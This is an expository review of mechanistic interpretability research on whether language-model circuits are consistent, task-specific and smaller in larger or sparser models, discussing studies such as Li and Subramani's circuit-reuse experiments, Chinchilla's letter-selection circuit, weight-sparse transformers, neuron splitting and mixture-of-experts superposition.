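The trend with size can reverse depending on how we count connections. A typical circuit has about 1.6 times as many connections in the 1.4-billion-parameter model as in the 160-million-parameter one, and two circuits together have about 1.9 times as many. But if we count only the connections that appear in all 15 circuits, the number falls by a third, from 531 in the smaller model to 350 in the larger one.

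## Whether one task has one mechanism of its own

Counting the units in a circuit makes most sense if the task has only one circuit. That assumption is doubtful, since repeated searches for a copying circuit found different, largely interchangeable ones in the same model. Li and Subramani test the assumption by checking whether a mechanism is consistent, meaning that the same units recur across examples of the task, and specific, meaning that those units differ from the ones other tasks use.

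Suppose the circuits for three Mary-and-John sentences contain the units {A, B, C, D}, {A, B, E, F} and {A, G, H, I}. Only A and B appear in at least half of the circuits, so they form the task's circuit. They make up 50%, 50% and 25% of the three individual circuits, so average reuse is 42%. Now suppose removing the addition circuit lowers accuracy on addition by 80 percentage points, while removing other tasks' circuits lowers it by an average of 50. The specificity gap is then 30 points.

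A mechanism can easily be consistent across examples of a task without being specific to that task. For instance, a layer that the model needs for all text would recur in every example of every task.

### Components recur, neurons differ

Li and Subramani applied both tests to five models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 families, with 2.6 to 4 billion parameters. Their six tasks were the Mary-and-John task, two-digit addition, true-or-false logic, multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects in a passage, easy science questions, and hard science questions. They extracted a separate circuit for each of 1,000 examples per task.

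To find the units that mattered for an example, they altered the input so that the right answer changed, for instance by swapping the two names. Testing every unit separately would take one run of the model per unit, so they estimated each unit's effect from its gradient:

$$\hat e_c=\bigl(a_c(x')-a_c(x)\bigr)\cdot\frac{\partial L}{\partial a_c}$$

Here $a_c(x)$ and $a_c(x')$ are the unit's activity on the original and altered inputs, and $L$ is the log-probability of the correct answer. If a neuron's activity falls from 2 to 0.5, and each unit of activity adds 0.1 to $L$, the estimated effect is −0.15. The main method, EAP-IG, averages the gradient over five points between the two inputs. A second method, RelP, uses a modified gradient.

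The highest-scoring 10% of units formed each example's circuit, and units that appeared in at least half of these circuits formed the task's circuit. The researchers did this once with attention heads and whole feed-forward layers (which they call "components") as the units, and once with individual neurons.

| | Components | Neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Median reuse across examples, EAP-IG | 88.6% | 3.9% |
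| Median reuse across examples, RelP | 78.4% | 4.5% |
| Average specificity gap, EAP-IG | 0.7 points | 29.4 points |
| Average specificity gap, RelP | 5.4 points | 26.8 points |

Component circuits were consistent but hardly specific, while neuron circuits were specific but hardly consistent. The few neurons that recurred were important. On average, removing them caused a larger drop in accuracy than removing the same number of random neurons, and the difference was about half of the model's original accuracy. The overall pattern also held when the researchers replaced activity with its average instead of zero.

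The components' lack of specificity is less surprising given what the circuits contained. A tenth of Gemma 2 2B's 234 components is about 24, and for addition nearly all of these were feed-forward layers, of which the model has only 26. Two tasks that each use 24 of the 26 layers must share at least 22, and a model that loses 22 feed-forward layers can do almost nothing. In Llama 3.2 3B, the average circuit for addition included all 28 feed-forward layers. Each layer has 8,192 neurons, so two tasks could use entirely different neurons and still seem to share every layer.

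Circuits also depend heavily on the method used to find them. EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks shared on average 56% of the components that appeared in either, but the EAP-IG and RelP circuits for the same task shared only 23%. In the two Gemma models, RelP selected many more attention heads and gave a specificity gap of about 13 points. In the other three models, the gap stayed close to zero.

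Addition was a partial exception to the overlap in components between tasks. When the researchers removed only the components that addition did not share with another task, accuracy fell by 95% on addition and by 25% on the other tasks. For each of the other five tasks, removing the unshared components lowered accuracy on other tasks about as much as on the task itself, or more.

In Gemma 2 2B, features from sparse autoencoders were about as specific as neurons. Average reuse was 17.3% for features and 9.4% for neurons, compared with at least 91% for components on every task. Circuits made of features were about a tenth the size of those made of neurons, with an average of 226 features against 2,242 neurons.

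That difference in size seems to conflict with *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026), which found that neurons describe a model's computation as sparsely as such features do. But much of the difference could come from how Li and Subramani selected units. For each example, they took a tenth of all neurons, about 24,000, but only a tenth of the features that changed between the two inputs, roughly 1,100 to 3,100. The feature circuits were therefore 8 to 22 times smaller before the researchers checked which units recurred.

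### The same steps with different names

Removing the neurons that recurred across Mary-and-John sentences left the models' accuracy on that task unchanged. Removing the recurring autoencoder features also had no effect on accuracy, and Gemma 2 2B still answered every sentence correctly without its 256 recurring features. One possible reason for the neuron result is that attention heads perform much of the computation, and the neuron circuits exclude them. That does not as easily explain the feature result, because the features come from the residual stream, which includes the heads' output.

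When the researchers instead removed each sentence's own highest-scoring features, the probability of the right name fell by a factor of at least 160,000. They conclude that the recurring features represent the sentence template, while the features that select the name differ from sentence to sentence. Some of the drop may reflect more general damage to the model, because this ablation removed several times as many features.

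A single, clean mechanism could produce this pattern. The same head can copy the remaining name whether it is "Mary" or "Frodo", but the information it copies has to be different. Likewise, a model might use different neurons for 47 + 63 and 12 + 25 while following the same steps. Low consistency among neurons is therefore weak evidence against a common mechanism for a task, and high consistency among components is weak evidence that the task has a dedicated one.

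### Whether a larger model could pass both tests

Li and Subramani conjecture that the trade-off might disappear in larger models, which may have enough capacity to give each task a circuit that is both stable across examples and distinct from other circuits. This applies the argument from spare capacity to whole tasks. They also say the trade-off might persist.

The three models tested are too close in size to show whether task specificity changes with scale. Under EAP-IG, the neuron-level specificity gap was 26 points in the 2.6-billion-parameter Gemma model, 20 in the 3.2-billion-parameter Llama model and 44 in the 4-billion-parameter Qwen model. The largest model had the largest gap, but the models come from different families. The Qwen model also started with higher accuracy than the other two on three of the six tasks, so its accuracy could fall further on those tasks.

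Spare capacity could easily improve specificity without improving consistency. If a neuron for all cars splits into neurons for taxis, vans and sports cars, the new neurons may serve fewer tasks, but fewer of them will recur across pictures of cars. The study tested a rough analogue by keeping the model the same size but using autoencoders with four times as many features, which tend to split broad features into narrower ones. Reuse stayed the same on two of the three tasks tested and fell slightly on addition, so the finer features did not make the circuits more consistent.

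In OLMo-2-1B, circuit reuse also fell during training, after peaking within the first 32 billion tokens. But the model's accuracy was near chance for most of that early period, so the circuits may have been reused because they represented the format of the questions rather than a way of answering them.

A direct test would give the same tasks to models from one family and select neurons by a rule other than taking the top 10% in each model. Taking the top 10% makes the circuit ten times as large in a model with ten times as many neurons, whether or not the task requires it.

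### Distributed and still readable

A mechanism with many neurons may still be easy to understand. Shone and Dunlap checked their interpretations of neurons' outputs by switching neurons off or moving their outputs to other layers. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of the cases they sampled, and its output kept roughly the same meaning across most layers.

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron as adding a single fixed vector to the residual stream, multiplied by its activity. This helps explain how a neuron can respond to unrelated inputs and still have a readable output. The neuron that promotes "John" for both a password-cracking program and a Gospel adds the same direction in both cases. An automated description of what activates it doesn't mention John, so someone who looked only at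 its inputs could miss what the two cases have in common.

The 1% figure describes what a neuron contributes on one occasion, so its output could still matter for different reasons on different occasions. Tigges and colleagues at Goodfire studied this by tracing which earlier neurons drive a neuron and which later ones use its output, then grouping the results into "modes". Most neurons had a single mode or one that was far more important than the rest. Some had more, such as a neuron for "Colorado" with a rare second role for "tornado". Two tasks can therefore use the same neuron in combination with different other neurons.

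Shone and Dunlap found that a fact usually depends on many neurons, most of them for related concepts, which shows how a distributed mechanism can remain readable. In an invented example, a model names the author of the fourth Gospel using 20 neurons for concepts such as the Bible, apostles, authors and common first names. Each neuron adds 0.4 to the lead of "John" over "Luke", and the rest of the model favours "Luke" by 4, so "John" leads by 4. Removing one neuron cuts the lead to 3.6, and the answer changes only after 11 removals.

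Twenty polysemantic neurons could produce the same numbers. Each might respond to a random mixture of features, so that only their sum is meaningful, as in the constructions for computing in superposition. We could not distinguish the two cases by ablating the neurons on this one question, but we could by testing them on others. A readable Bible neuron should also help with questions about Moses and have little effect on questions about chemistry. Readable neurons also differ from redundant copies, because each supplies a different piece of evidence.

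They are not dedicated to the fact, though. The Bible neuron has a clear meaning partly because it represents something more general than who wrote one Gospel, and deleting it would also damage the model's other knowledge about the Bible.

### Choosing a letter in Chinchilla

An earlier attempt to trace a mechanism in a large model found both clear and messy parts. In *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied how Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter language model, answers multiple-choice questions. They examined how it gets from the text of the correct option to the letter A, B, C or D, but not how it knows which option is correct.

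The researchers first measured how much each attention head and feed-forward layer directly raised the score of the correct letter. Of the 5,120 heads and 80 feed-forward layers, 32 heads and 13 feed-forward layers supplied 80% of the total positive effect. The researchers then ran the model on one question but gave these 45 components the activity they had on another question with a different answer. This shifted most of the model's performance to the other question's letter.

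The most important heads, called correct letter heads, attend from the end of the prompt to the label of the correct option and copy that letter to the output. Earlier heads supply the information for this step by moving it from the text of the correct option to the end of the prompt. The 45 units include only those with a large direct effect on the answer, so they are the last stage of the circuit. The count also treats each feed-forward layer as one unit, so it doesn't show how many neurons take part.

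Other units in the last stage were less general. Some heads attended mostly to one fixed letter regardless of which answer was correct. Most of the feed-forward layers contributed strongly when one or two particular letters were correct, but had little effect or were even somewhat harmful when the answer was another letter. Lieberum and colleagues conclude that an ability that looks general can come from a combination of general and non-general parts.

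Even the correct letter heads were only partly understandable. The researchers could reduce the information these heads use to find the right label to three dimensions without hurting performance. Three dimensions are just enough to place four labels at equal distances from each other, and the labels did form a rough tetrahedron.

The heads seem to use both an option's position in the list and something specific to the letters A, B, C and D. If the three dimensions represented only position, the heads should work equally well with any labels. But with random capital letters as labels, the three-dimensional version recovered only a third to a half of the loss. Changing the punctuation between the options made no significant difference.

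The study could not compare sizes, because only the largest Chinchilla model could do the task. On a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, the versions with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters chose the correct letter about 25% of the time, the same as guessing, while the largest chose it 68% of the time. Lieberum and colleagues thought the smaller models probably failed because multiple-choice questions were rare in the training data, not because the task was inherently hard. Results from newer models support this. Gemma 2 2B, which is far smaller than the 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model, answered all of Li and Subramani's questions about colours correctly by letter, so a comparison across sizes should now be feasible.

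In a forum post also titled *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, Neel Nanda, who co-wrote the study, guessed that circuits are about equally messy at all scales. He took this as a reason to investigate the messiness in small models, where experiments are faster.

### Why a model might use several cues at once

A comment under Nanda's post, apparently from a member of the project, gives a reason to expect messy circuits in models of any size. A model can identify the third option by its position in the list, its label C, or the two wrong answers before it. Training rewards correct predictions, so it doesn't push a model that can use all three cues towards a single clean solution.

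If the cues make different mistakes, combining them improves accuracy. Suppose that the model has to choose between two letters, and that each of three cues is right 80% of the time, independently of the others. A majority vote is right if all three are right or exactly two are:

$$0.8^3 + 3\times 0.8^2\times 0.2 = 0.896$$

Using all three cues cuts the error rate from 20% to about 10%. Each cue may have its own readable neurons, but the whole mechanism uses more neurons than a single cue would need, and removing one cue reduces performance only to a limited extent.

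The cues can also mix if the second option always has the label B during training, because nothing then pushes the model to separate "second" from "B". The comment suggests that randomising the labels during training might make the features cleaner. It also predicts that limited capacity would keep the representation distributed even with unlimited data, though perhaps with interpretable features.

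A larger model could have a more diffuse mechanism or a cleaner one. It can detect more cues, which would add units to the mechanism, but it may also have one cue so reliable that the rest hardly matter. In a vote weighted by reliability, a cue that is right 99% of the time has a weight of $\ln 99 \approx 4.6$, and one that is right 80% of the time has a weight of $\ln 4 \approx 1.4$. Two of the weaker cues have a combined weight of only 2.8, so they cannot overrule the strong one, but they would still change how confident the model is. Language models are rewarded for accurate probabilities as well as correct answers, so training might preserve the weaker cues even when they never change the answer.

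### When several tasks share a step

Tasks may share units because they share a step, so a circuit's lack of specificity to one task need not be a defect. In an experiment reviewed by Li and Subramani, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick found that the Mary-and-John circuit in GPT-2 Medium shared 78% of its attention heads with the circuit for a task about coloured objects. Both tasks require picking one item out of several in the text, so a shared method is plausible.

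Overlap between circuits alone can't establish that a task has one mechanism of its own, because unrelated tasks such as addition and science questions also share many components. In Llama 3.2 3B, 17 components belonged to the circuits of all six tasks, and they seem to be general-purpose. Fourteen were feed-forward layers and three were attention heads. One head sent 7.9 times as much attention to the marker at the start of the text as to the rest of the prompt, and the other two attended to relevant words whatever the task was.

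Comparing related and unrelated tasks can help show whether neurons perform a step that only some tasks share or are used for tasks in general. If a group of neurons detects repeated names, removing it should harm the Mary-and-John task and other tasks that depend on repeated names, but not addition. The average specificity gap obscures this difference because it treats all other tasks alike. For example, Li and Subramani's easy and hard science questions had overlapping neuron circuits, so removing the circuit for one set can also harm performance on the other. That harm lowers the gap for both sets, even if the shared neurons are used only for science questions.

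Sharing neurons between tasks can make a model's circuits cleaner but less specific to each task. Suppose a small model has 10 neurons for finding the opposite of a word in English, another 10 for French and another 10 for Chinese, while a larger model has 12 neurons that do this in all three languages. The larger model uses fewer neurons in total, and each can have a single meaning that doesn't depend on the language. But the English task now uses 12 neurons instead of 10, and deleting them would also damage the French and Chinese tasks.

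Models may also tend to reuse neurons when they learn something new. Shone and Dunlap compared models before and after fine-tuning, which is further training on a narrower set of data, and found that the fine-tuned models reused functions their neurons already had. Li and Subramani suggest that such reuse may help models generalise, because they can apply the same retrieval step in a new context. If so, a larger model might use its extra capacity to improve shared steps, and its circuits for individual tasks could become easier to read but less specific to those tasks.

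## Training that makes extra capacity produce smaller circuits

Ordinary training does little to keep the circuit for a task small, partly because the weight-decay penalty is the same for one ReLU neuron as for several scaled-down copies of it. Researchers can encourage smaller circuits by limiting how many connections a model has, then test whether a model with more capacity performs the same task with a smaller circuit.

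### A limit on nonzero weights

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained small transformers on Python code while keeping most of the weights at zero. After each training step, they kept only the largest weights in each matrix and reset the others to zero. They began by allowing every weight to be nonzero and gradually reduced how many could be, usually over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero.

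Each neuron in such a model can read from only a few entries of the residual stream and write to only a few. A second neuron doing the same job would use up connections that could lower the loss elsewhere, so training favours compact mechanisms.

To measure circuits, the researchers wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model has to choose between two continuations of a piece of code. For each task, they trained a set of on-off switches, one per unit, to keep the task loss low with as few units as possible. Switching a unit off fixed its activity at its average over the training data. The target task loss was 0.15, which corresponds to a typical probability of about 86% for the right answer. They then counted the connections among the remaining units. Each connection is a single nonzero weight, so this measure is much finer than counting links between whole attention heads.

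The sparse model's circuits were about 16 times smaller than those of an ordinary model with a similar loss on general code. When the researchers removed only a task's circuit from the sparse model, performance on that task became much worse, so the rest of the model had no complete spare copy of the circuit.

Part of the 16-fold difference may come from the counting method. The switches remove units rather than weights, and an ordinary model has a nonzero weight for almost every pair of units that could be connected. If 40 entries of the stream feed 40 neurons, an ordinary model has 1,600 connections between them, while a sparse model with the same 80 units might have only 100. The result is therefore strong evidence of fewer connections but weaker evidence of fewer neurons.

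### Two circuits in a sparse model

One task is to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The sparse model's circuit for this task has 12 units and 9 connections, counting each residual stream entry that a component reads or writes as a unit.

Two neurons in the first feed-forward layer respond to the opening quotation mark. One is active for both single and double marks, so it signals that a string has begun. The other is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. At the end of the string, an attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark, then copies the second neuron's signal to the current position. There, the copied signal raises the score of a double closing mark if it is positive, or a single one if it is negative.

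This circuit is compact but not fully dedicated to the task. Its two neurons and its attention channels have 41 connections to the rest of the model, and the task uses only nine of them. Only some of its units have a single meaning across the whole training set.

A second circuit decides whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. An attention head averages an "open bracket" signal over all the text so far, and a later head checks whether the average is high enough for a nested list. Two open brackets in 40 tokens give the same average as one in 20, so Gao and colleagues predicted from the circuit that the model could mistake a long nested list for a flat one. The complete model did make this mistake.

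The researchers' diagram of this second circuit has seven units and four connections, but they simplified it by hand, leaving out 11 attention channels and 48 neurons that seemed to repeat or amplify the same signal and rescaling the remaining signal to compensate. Limiting the number of connections had therefore not removed all the redundancy, even in a circuit they chose because it looked simple.

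### More width with the same number of connections

The most direct evidence about model size comes from sparse models of different widths but the same number of layers. Gao and colleagues found that widening these models improves the trade-off between circuit size and capability, measured by loss on general code. The table shows this effect separately from the effects of two other changes.

| Change | Loss on general code | Size of task circuits |
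|---|---|---|
| Fewer nonzero weights, same total number of weights | Worse | Smaller |
| Larger total, same number of nonzero weights | Better | Smaller |
| Longer training | Better | Generally larger |

The second row is close to a proper fixed-task comparison because the tasks and the target loss stay the same. The number of connections falls, as well as their share. Doubling a model's width while keeping the same number of nonzero weights halves the average number of connections per neuron. The wider model also has more places for those weights, so computations that would have shared a unit in the narrower model can have separate ones.

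Other measures of cleanness do not always improve as circuits get smaller. The researchers tested whether units behave like simple on-off signals by restricting each unit in a circuit to two values. Increasing the total number of weights tended to make this restriction easier to impose, although the results were noisy. Increasing the number of nonzero weights also helped, even though it makes circuits larger. A smaller circuit can therefore have units that are harder to describe, because the strength of their activity matters.

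Circuits for the more complex tasks still contained polysemantic units. Concepts were spread over several units that also did other work, though much less than in ordinary models. Gao and colleagues suggest that a little superposition may be useful to any model, or that separating the concepts may take millions of units per layer instead of thousands.

These models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation for training and use as ordinary models of similar ability, partly because current chips are designed to multiply full matrices. Gao and colleagues had difficulty going beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the models interpretable, whereas ordinary language models commonly have billions.

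### Splitting neurons without adding weights

Kong, Subramanian and colleagues (2026), in *Expand Neurons, Not Parameters*, also fixed the number of nonzero weights, but they added neurons to networks they had already trained. They split each neuron into several new ones and divided its inputs among them without overlap. Each new neuron kept a copy of the original's output weights. They then deleted the smallest weights to return to the original number of nonzero weights, and continued training.

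The first test used a logic task with 32 inputs in eight groups of four. The right answer is "yes" if all four inputs in at least one group are on. An ordinary network with eight neurons was right 78.7% of the time. Splitting each neuron in two raised accuracy to 99.4% when every group's inputs stayed together, and to 88.7% with a random division of the inputs.

Splitting also reduced interference. In related runs with eight groups, the average feature capacity of a group rose from 0.49 in the ordinary network to 0.87 after splitting by group and 0.86 after random splitting.

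Kong and colleagues explain the improvement by counting collisions. Suppose each group has $k$ inputs. A neuron can detect a group only if it reads all $k$ of them, and two groups collide in a neuron that reads all $2k$ of their inputs. In the original network, every neuron reads everything, so every pair of groups collides in every neuron. After each neuron splits into $\alpha$ new ones, a new neuron reads any given input with probability $1/\alpha$, and so reads all $2k$ with probability of about $\alpha^{-2k}$. There are $\alpha$ times as many neurons, so the number of collisions changes by a factor of about

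$$\alpha\cdot\alpha^{-2k}=\alpha^{-(2k-1)}$$

For groups of four and neurons split in two, this is 1/128.

A random split can also separate inputs that belong to the same group. With 32 inputs and eight neurons each split in two, there is about a 43% chance that no new neuron receives all four of a given group's inputs. This probably explains much of the gap between 88.7% and 99.4%. According to the theory, the original network would need about 41 neurons for a 95% chance that at least one new neuron covers each group.

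The theory assumes that each new neuron's inputs are chosen independently, so two neurons can receive the same input and some inputs may be lost. This differs slightly from the method Kong and colleagues used. When they tested a version with independently chosen inputs, it generally did worse than their own method and, with many new neurons per original, even worse than the ordinary network. Extra neurons are therefore not enough by themselves, and fewer collisions may not be the whole explanation. It may also matter that the new neurons together still receive every input the original did.

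The method also worked on images. In one test, a separate network, CLIP, turned each CIFAR-100 image into a list of numbers, and a small classifier used them to assign the image to one of 100 classes. Random splitting helped most when the classifier had few neurons.

| Neurons before splitting | Accuracy without splitting | Accuracy with random splitting |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 32.7% | 51.3% |
| 8 | 57.8% | 65.9% |
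| 16 | 69.7% | 72.8% |
| 32 | 76.4% | 77.1% |
| 128 | 79.2% | 79.3% |

The gain almost disappears at 128 neurons, as we would expect if splitting helps by relieving a shortage of capacity. The shortage also depends on the number of classes, so a larger network can benefit about as much as a smaller one if it has proportionally more classes to learn. Random splitting raised accuracy by 0.8 percentage points with 10 neurons and 40 classes, and by 0.9 points with 25 neurons and 100 classes. With 25 neurons and only 40 classes, the gain was 0.15 points.

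These experiments link extra neurons to less interference and better performance, but they do not measure the smallest circuit for a task. A split network may well use more neurons than the original, each with fewer connections. The networks were also small, and none was a transformer.

### Mixture-of-experts models

Elhage and colleagues argue that mixture-of-experts models should need less superposition because they do not compute every neuron for every token. Suppose one neuron responds to cats, which appear in 1% of inputs, and to cars, which appear in 2%. An ordinary layer computes every neuron each time, so replacing this neuron with two, one for each, doubles the computation.

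If a model could run only its active neurons, the shared neuron would run on about 3% of inputs, and the separate ones on 1% and 2%. The two separate neurons would together use about as much computation as the shared one, and they would avoid interference. Real mixture-of-experts models avoid only some of the computation on inactive neurons, because they skip whole experts rather than individual neurons. Elhage and colleagues say the ideal case is probably too optimistic.

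Chaudhari, Nuer and Thorstenson (2025), in *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts*, tested the idea by dividing the toy model of Elhage and colleagues into experts. Each model had 100 features and 20 dimensions, either all in one layer or divided among 4, 10 or 20 experts. The undivided model represented the most features per dimension. This ratio fell towards one with more experts, so superposition decreased.

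The undivided model also had a lower loss, although the difference became small with many experts. In a smaller example with six dimensions, the undivided model represented ten features, while a model with three experts represented eight. Mixture-of-experts models may therefore have less superposition partly because they leave some features out.

Chaudhari and colleagues attribute the decrease to sparser routing, in which a smaller fraction of the experts is active at once. But in the comparison with 100 features, that fraction stayed between 20% and 25%, so the result is better evidence for the effect of having more, smaller experts. They also use "monosemantic" to mean less superposition, not that each neuron has one meaning.

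The main evidence from real language models is Herbst and colleagues' finding that neurons in experts are less polysemantic than those in ordinary layers. They tested 12 models on 58 properties, including parts of speech and features of computer code. Comparing OLMoE-1B-7B with OLMo-7B, an ordinary model, helps separate the effect of routing from that of size. Both have about 7 billion parameters, but OLMoE-1B-7B uses only about 1 billion for each token, while OLMo-7B uses all of them. The best single neurons in OLMoE-1B-7B identified the properties more accurately than those in OLMo-7B.

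This supports the prediction of Elhage and colleagues, although some of the difference could come from how the router sorts tokens. Herbst and colleagues also report the best expert for each property, and other experts may represent the same property with different neurons. If the router sent Mary-and-John sentences to several experts, the model might need a separate set of neurons in each. The task could then require more neurons overall, even if each one were clean.

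### Concepts built into training

Guide Labs claims that its training recipe makes a model's representations more disentangled as the model grows. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026), company researchers Madsen, Ismail and colleagues label the training text with more than 33,000 concepts and add a module just before the output layer. The module divides the model's final state into known concepts, concepts the model discovers itself, and a remainder. The company trained models over a thousandfold range of computation. According to Guide Labs' *Interpretability Has Scaling Laws* (2026), more parameters mainly improve how well a model detects and separates concepts, while more data brings those concepts closer to their human labels.

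This is limited evidence about circuits. Training directly rewards the module for detecting the labelled concepts and for keeping known and discovered concepts separate, and larger models might just be better at meeting these goals, as they are at predicting text. The measurements also cover only the module at the end of the model, so they do not show whether earlier layers use fewer neurons or connections for any particular task.

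### Ordinary models grow differently

Gao and colleagues found in sparse models that extra capacity can make a task's circuit smaller when training limits the number of connections. Ordinary training has no such limit. Doubling an ordinary transformer's width gives its weight matrices about four times as many weights, nearly all nonzero, and each neuron twice as many connections. In a sparse model with a fixed number of nonzero weights, the same widening halves the connections per neuron. Large language models also usually train on a great deal of text, and longer training generally enlarged the sparse models' circuits. The benefit of width in sparse models therefore may not carry over to ordinary ones.

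Even so, sparse and ordinary models may perform some tasks in similar ways. Ordinary models of similar ability also made mistakes on long nested lists, which suggests that they too count brackets using some kind of average. In general, many of the same tokens were hard for both kinds of model to predict.

To connect sparse and ordinary models more directly, Gao and colleagues also trained a sparse model to match an ordinary one layer by layer, with linear maps that translate activity between them. They then changed the activity of a sparse-model unit that represents the type of quotation mark from "double" to "single". When they translated this change into the ordinary model, that model became much more likely to close the string with a single mark. A similar test on another task had a weaker effect.

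The ordinary model therefore seems to represent the same distinction, but possibly much more diffusely, because the translation can turn a change in one sparse unit into small changes across the ordinary model's whole residual stream. We could not infer from a match between the two models how many neurons the ordinary model uses to compute the distinction, or whether that number falls as the ordinary model gets larger.
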